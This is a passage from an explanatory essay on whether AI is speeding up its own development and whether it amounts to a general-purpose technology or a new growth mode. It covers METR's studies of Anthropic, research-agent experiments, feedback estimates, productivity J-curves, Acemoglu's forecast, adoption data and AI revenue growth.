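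Both companies have an interest in how their progress looks, and both chose their own measures. OpenAI acknowledges that amounts of code are hard to interpret, that the computing power available to its researchers also grew, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models for one of its risk reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and criticised the survey's sample size, its questions and their framing. It also cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR warned that AI research could speed up a great deal before anyone fully automates it, so the lack of any AL5 work doesn't show that nothing has changed.

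### Agents that could do the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of the harder parts of research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

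They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The human team only fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

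The failures matter for the supposed advantages of machine intelligence. The agents could search the whole web, and their literature reviews impressed the original authors. But the finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work, citing 36 and 16 sources, compared with 69 and 52 in the human papers. AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. In these cases, getting the relevant knowledge was much easier for the agents than judging what to do with it.

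The experiment also suggests that a thousand copies of a model might explore little more than one does, if they tend to abandon the same good ideas. Both agents began with sensible ideas, dropped them after small tests, and settled on weak negative results. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but stopped after five. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

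Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Other AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one of three submitted to a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give such successes little weight, because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much open-ended research AI development needs. If much of that development consists of improving a measurable score, agents may already be good at the part that matters most.

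### How strong is the feedback?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the research produces still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The result is a product of three effects:

- how much extra research effort improves algorithms in the long run
- how much better AI adds to research effort
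- how much better algorithms improve AI.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capabilities by combining results from many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate is that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

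Dividing the 9% figure by the 15% threshold gives a feedback strength of roughly 0.6. A 10% improvement would then lead to another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. In the long run, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, but it would not keep accelerating. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it has the same weaknesses as other staff surveys.

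METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, with access to confidential research and unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

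This is stronger evidence than the companies' own figures, because outsiders analysed the data and measured results instead of activity. It is consistent with the September estimate, since feedback with a strength of 0.6 could alone account for progress nearly twice as fast. The two are not fully independent, because the September paper's lead author works at METR. The November study also covers only one company, and higher benchmark scores may not mean equally large gains in useful work.

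Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Part of the gap between 12 and 1.7 arises because 12 is for the newest model and 1.7 is an average over a year. People probably also overestimate how much AI helps them, and some steps in research remain slow.

METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, although AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training. Readers can't fully check the finding about bottlenecks because, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted related material. He thinks that, on a simple extrapolation, AI that builds its own successors could be less than a year away,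 but he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may still appear.

Faster AI research could also leave most other knowledge growing at its old pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise this many times. It is much harder to check whether a new way of teaching children or running a farm is better. Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost nothing, efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until someone speeds up the other. For trades that nobody has recorded in detail, developers would first have to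 collect the data, which they could do only as fast as people or robots did the work.

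## Is AI a general-purpose technology or a new growth mode?

AI meets the usual definition of a general-purpose technology, but it has not changed the growth rate of the world economy, so it isn't a new growth mode yet. It could become both, since the steam engine was a general-purpose technology that also helped to start the industrial mode. Electricity and computers spread through the economy while growth continued at roughly its old pace. People who expect AI to have a larger effect think it could keep making research more productive, or replace workers altogether.

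### Two per cent a year since the 1870s

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electric motors, for example, led people to invent washing machines and power tools. These increased the demand for electricity, which made better generators more profitable. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson thought machine learning could meet all three conditions. The case is stronger now that one model can write software, summarise contracts and help run experiments.

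Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time. Several of them automated parts of research, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

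A technology can greatly raise an economy's output without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose electric motors eventually let people produce 20% more per hour, and factories take 20 years to install them. Growth is about 0.9 percentage points higher for those 20 years and then returns to its old rate, though output stays 20% higher. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention whose effect on growth fades once everyone has it. Computers may have had a similar effect. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, cites a 2010 study that put the gain from information technology at about 14% of US GDP. Spread over 30 years, that gain adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

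Each new technology may also have made up for dwindling gains from an older one. Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years kept growth from slowing. In an early version of their work on automation, Jones and Tonetti calculated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even though existing machines kept improving. Balsinde, summarising a talk on the same project, attributes only about half of past growth to automation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. By either estimate, growth would have been much slower without new technologies.

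If that is right, AI might only keep growth near 2%, which would still be valuable. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6% afterwards, which suggests that the previous generation of technologies can add little more growth.

### Why the gains arrive late

When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate). It sped up only during and after the First World War, more than 30 years after Thomas Edison opened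 his first power station.

Steam raised productivity even more slowly than computers did. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam did little for British productivity before 1830 because the industries using it were such a small part of the economy.

AI may be quicker than electricity to reach users. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) measures the time from a breakthrough to the first usable product. Electricity took 14 years, from Edison's power station to the transmission line at Niagara Falls, while personal computers and AI took six years each. These lags depend on the choice of events, since Edison's station was already selling electricity in 1882. They also end when a product goes on sale, before most companies have reorganised their work around it.

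That reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. A firm's 100 employees might produce $10 million of output a year. If ten of them leave their usual jobs to redesign the firm's work around AI, output falls to $9 million, and statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the new methods as output. Later, all 100 employees use those methods and produce $12 million a year. The statistics now exaggerate the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

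Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern of a dip followed by a rise the productivity J-curve. They estimate the hidden investment from how far a company's stock market value exceeds the cost of its buildings and equipment. By this method, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year from the end of 2004, which explains part of the productivity slowdown only if it had been widening more slowly before then.

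The method is also less reliable during stock market booms. A high share price may reflect useful new ways of working, but it may also reflect monopoly power or investors' excitement, and all of these would look like hidden investment. The J-curve gives a good reason not to dismiss AI on the basis of slow productivity growth so far. It can't show that a productivity boom is coming, since a technology that never fulfils its promise would also begin with heavy spending and disappointing results.

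### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the path of electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to describe technologies that can transform society but remain tools that people control. Their main argument is that three processes run at different speeds: inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to change how they work. A new model can appear within months, but new ways of working can take years to spread. They expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

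They also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform the economy "over decades".

This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a few years, but a weaker one against AI being a new growth mode. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually without being like those before it. The history of growth modes supports this objection. Farming took thousands of years to outgrow foraging, and an observer in its first few centuries would have seen only a useful new way to get food, spreading slowly.

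Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption also assumes existing organisations have to change. A new company could begin with AI doing most of its work and take customers from older ones. Regulators and customers would still slow such a company in medicine or aviation, but less in advertising or software.

### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu quantified the modest view in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if part of the economy becomes more efficient, total output rises by roughly that gain multiplied by the part's share of the economy. A 10% saving in a tenth of the economy therefore raises output by about 1%.

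Acemoglu needed two numbers, the share of work that AI would affect within ten years and the average saving.

- Studies suggested that AI could affect about 19.9% of work, weighted by wages. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all work.
- In experiments, AI reduced labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work in question, so total costs would fall by about 14.4%.

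Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, the rise in productivity over the whole decade. GDP would rise more, by 0.9% to 1.6%, because higher productivity encourages companies to invest.

The simplest reply is to change the inputs. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments with early chatbots, which could not do long tasks alone. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with other studies and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. But even generous inputs produce a small gain. If companies used AI for all the work it could affect, and saved twice as much, productivity would rise by 5.7%, or about three years of normal growth.

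A more fundamental reply is that the calculation leaves out most of what could make AI different. It covers savings in existing work, so it gives little weight to new products or faster research. It also fixes the share of affected work at about a fifth, although AI systems can do much more now than in 2024.

Automating all mental work would raise GDP less than one might expect if weak links strongly limit output. In an illustrative calculation that Conversable Economist reports, Jones finds that replacing all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. A CES combination gives the same result if half the inputs become free and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2, which is the value Jones uses in his model, according to Bayesian Investor. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double. Economists have little evidence about how well physical work could substitute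 for free mental work, so the gain could be much larger than 19%.

White House economists also object to the lowest estimates because AI-related investment was already adding to American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later makes good use of it, whereas Acemoglu was estimating the lasting gain from using AI.

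The White House chapter also collects forecasts from other economists, the consultancy Oxford Economics and the bank Goldman Sachs. The highest total comes from a Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro and colleagues. The last column of the table converts each total into extra growth per year.

| Forecast | Total effect on GDP | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% after 10 years | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
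| Oxford Economics | 1.8% to 4% after 8 years | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% after 10 years | 0.7 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% after 10 years | 1.8 to 3.8 points |

The chapter then mentions Hanson's 2001 model, in which machines do every job and the economy grows by 45% a year. At that rate, the economy would be about 40 times larger after ten years, whereas Aldasoro and colleagues' upper figure is 45% growth in total over ten years. The White House economists leave Hanson's case out of their analysis, which deals with AI that can do only part of human work.

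### An invention that helps people invent

A third possibility is that AI mainly affects growth by improving research. An earlier invention of this kind was hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches described in a 1957 study as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders had learned a method for creating superior corn, but they had to apply it separately to each region's soil and climate. Farmers in Alabama got suitable hybrids years after farmers in Iowa.

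Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea of a general-purpose technology to AI in 2018. They contrasted industrial robots, which mostly do particular jobs, with deep learning, which researchers in many fields can use to find patterns and make predictions. They found that research on learning systems had shifted strongly towards applications in other fields from about 2009. Baily and colleagues say generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but they warn that companies have usually taken a long time to adopt revolutionary technologies.

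In a later paper, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, say that both kinds of invention have long-lasting effects on productivity growth. In Jones's model of research, a single improvement raises growth only for a time, so the effect lasts only if the method keeps improving. If the method makes researchers m% more productive every year, the long-run growth of knowledge becomes:

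growth = (λn + m) / (1 − φ)

If λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year (n), knowledge grows by 1.5% a year without AI. If AI makes researchers 3% more productive each year, growth rises slowly towards (4.5% + 3%) / 3, or 2.5% a year, and is about 2.2% after 20 years. It stays at 2.5% only while AI keeps raising researchers' productivity by 3% a year.

Scientists' tools were already improving while growth stayed near 2%. Those improvements presumably account for part of that 2%, so AI would have to improve research faster than earlier tools did to raise growth above that rate. Work inside AI companies suggests that it can do so for software, but there is much less evidence for chemistry or medicine.

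### When the technology replaces workers

Earlier general-purpose technologies left plenty of work that only people could do. A spinning machine replaced spinners, but its owner still needed mechanics, clerks and salespeople, and the money customers saved on cloth paid for other people's work. Human labour therefore stayed scarce, and the economy couldn't grow much faster than people could find better ways to use that labour.

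If machines could do all the work, owners could produce workers the way they produce other equipment. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes this as a change from an economy limited by human intelligence to one where intelligence is easy to reproduce. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) calls AI "synthetic labor" as well as a general-purpose technology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that no earlier technology could speed up its own development without people.

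The usual reply is that people have been automating work for 150 years without speeding up growth. Jones extrapolates from that record. According to Bayesian Investor, his model assumes that each year machines take over about 2% of the tasks people still do. At that rate, people would still do half of today's human tasks after 35 years and about 13% after a century.

A single system that could learn most jobs would break with that record, but its effect on growth would still depend on how much work was automated. As long as people were essential to a substantial part of production, AI would affect growth much as a very good general-purpose technology does. The economy could grow as fast as it built machines only when little essential human work remained.

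### How the predictions differ

The table turns each view into an invented path for income per head. The figures illustrate the differences and are not forecasts.

| View | Growth of income per head | Income after 10 years | Income after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the old pace going | 2% a year throughout | 1.22 times | 2.7 times |
| Ordinary general-purpose technology | 2.5% for 20 years, then 2% | 1.28 times | 3 times |
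| Method of invention that keeps improving | 3% a year throughout | 1.34 times | 4.4 times |
| Machines replace workers | 2% for 20 years, then doubling every 4 years | 1.22 times | about 270 times |

A real change would be less sudden than the one in the last row. Doubling times might fall from 35 years to 20, then 10, then 4, before settling at a new steady value. That continuing fall would be the clearest sign of a new mode, whereas the two views in the middle rows predict an increase in the growth rate that fades or levels off.

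Ten years of data might not be enough to tell which view is right. Machines that will eventually replace workers may add nothing to growth in the first decade, while an ordinary technology may add half a percentage point. Normal fluctuations in growth are often larger than that difference.

### Growth and adoption so far

World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so AI does not yet pass the output-based tests for a growth mode. In November 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* still described AI as in a period of sustained investment before widespread productivity gains, as electricity and computing once were.

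American spending on software and information-processing equipment, which makes up a quarter of all US investment, grew at an annual rate of 28% in the first half of 2025, compared with 5.5% in 2024. Much of the hardware is imported, and imports don't count towards GDP, so the spending adds less to American output than its size suggests. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats investment, companies' use of AI and data centres' demand for electricity as preconditions for a deeper change in how companies work, not as proof of growth.

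Measures of AI adoption vary widely. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from less than 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The White House chapter also cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, and another in which about 40% of workers used generative AI at work. These figures can all be correct, because an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a worker using AI even if the firm hasn't changed how it produces goods or services.

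After the Census Bureau reworded its survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, six points a year, it would take about ten more years to reach 80%. That is fast compared with factory electrification but much slower than the models are improving, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The share also counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has automated half its work.

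### Could AI revenue outgrow the economy?

AI companies' sales may be a sign of a new sector growing inside the old economy. By late 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were each more than tripling their AI revenue every year. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. The two companies' combined total of about $105 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion.

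If this revenue kept tripling every year while the rest of the economy grew by 5% a year in money terms, it would rise from 0.1% to 1% of the whole economy in a little over two years, and to half in less than seven. If it only doubled each year, as OpenAI has projected for its revenue from 2026 to 2028, it would reach half in about 11 years.

But GDP measures value added, not revenue. If an AI company sells $100 of access to its model and pays a cloud company $70 for computing, it has added only $30 of value. If a law firm buys that access, its payment is a cost of producing legal advice. GDP then rises only if the firm produces more or better advice, or if the people it no longer needs produce something else. Some AI revenue also replaces spending on older software or human translators.

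Revenue can also understate how fast AI use is growing. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) reproduces an abstract by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who found that the price of what they call intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. If revenue triples while prices fall by 90%, customers are buying 30 times as much. Computer use also grew as prices fell, but computers didn't become a dominant sector. In Jones's slides, information technology's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as people found new uses.

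Fast early growth is also common among successful companies. OpenAI's revenue has so far grown much as Google's and Uber's did in their early years. The White House chapter's chart of rapid growth includes Moderna, whose sales soared when it began selling Covid vaccines and collapsed after the pandemic. OpenAI's projected revenue would outpace that of earlier technology companies, but companies often miss their projections.

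AI revenue would become a much better test of whether AI is a new growth mode if it kept tripling for a few more years. The yearly increase would equal about 0.2% of today's world output in the first year, 0.6% in the second, 1.8% in the third and 5.4% in the fourth. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so by around 2030 AI sales would have to grow more slowly, take a large amount of spending away from other products, or come with visibly faster growth in the world economy.
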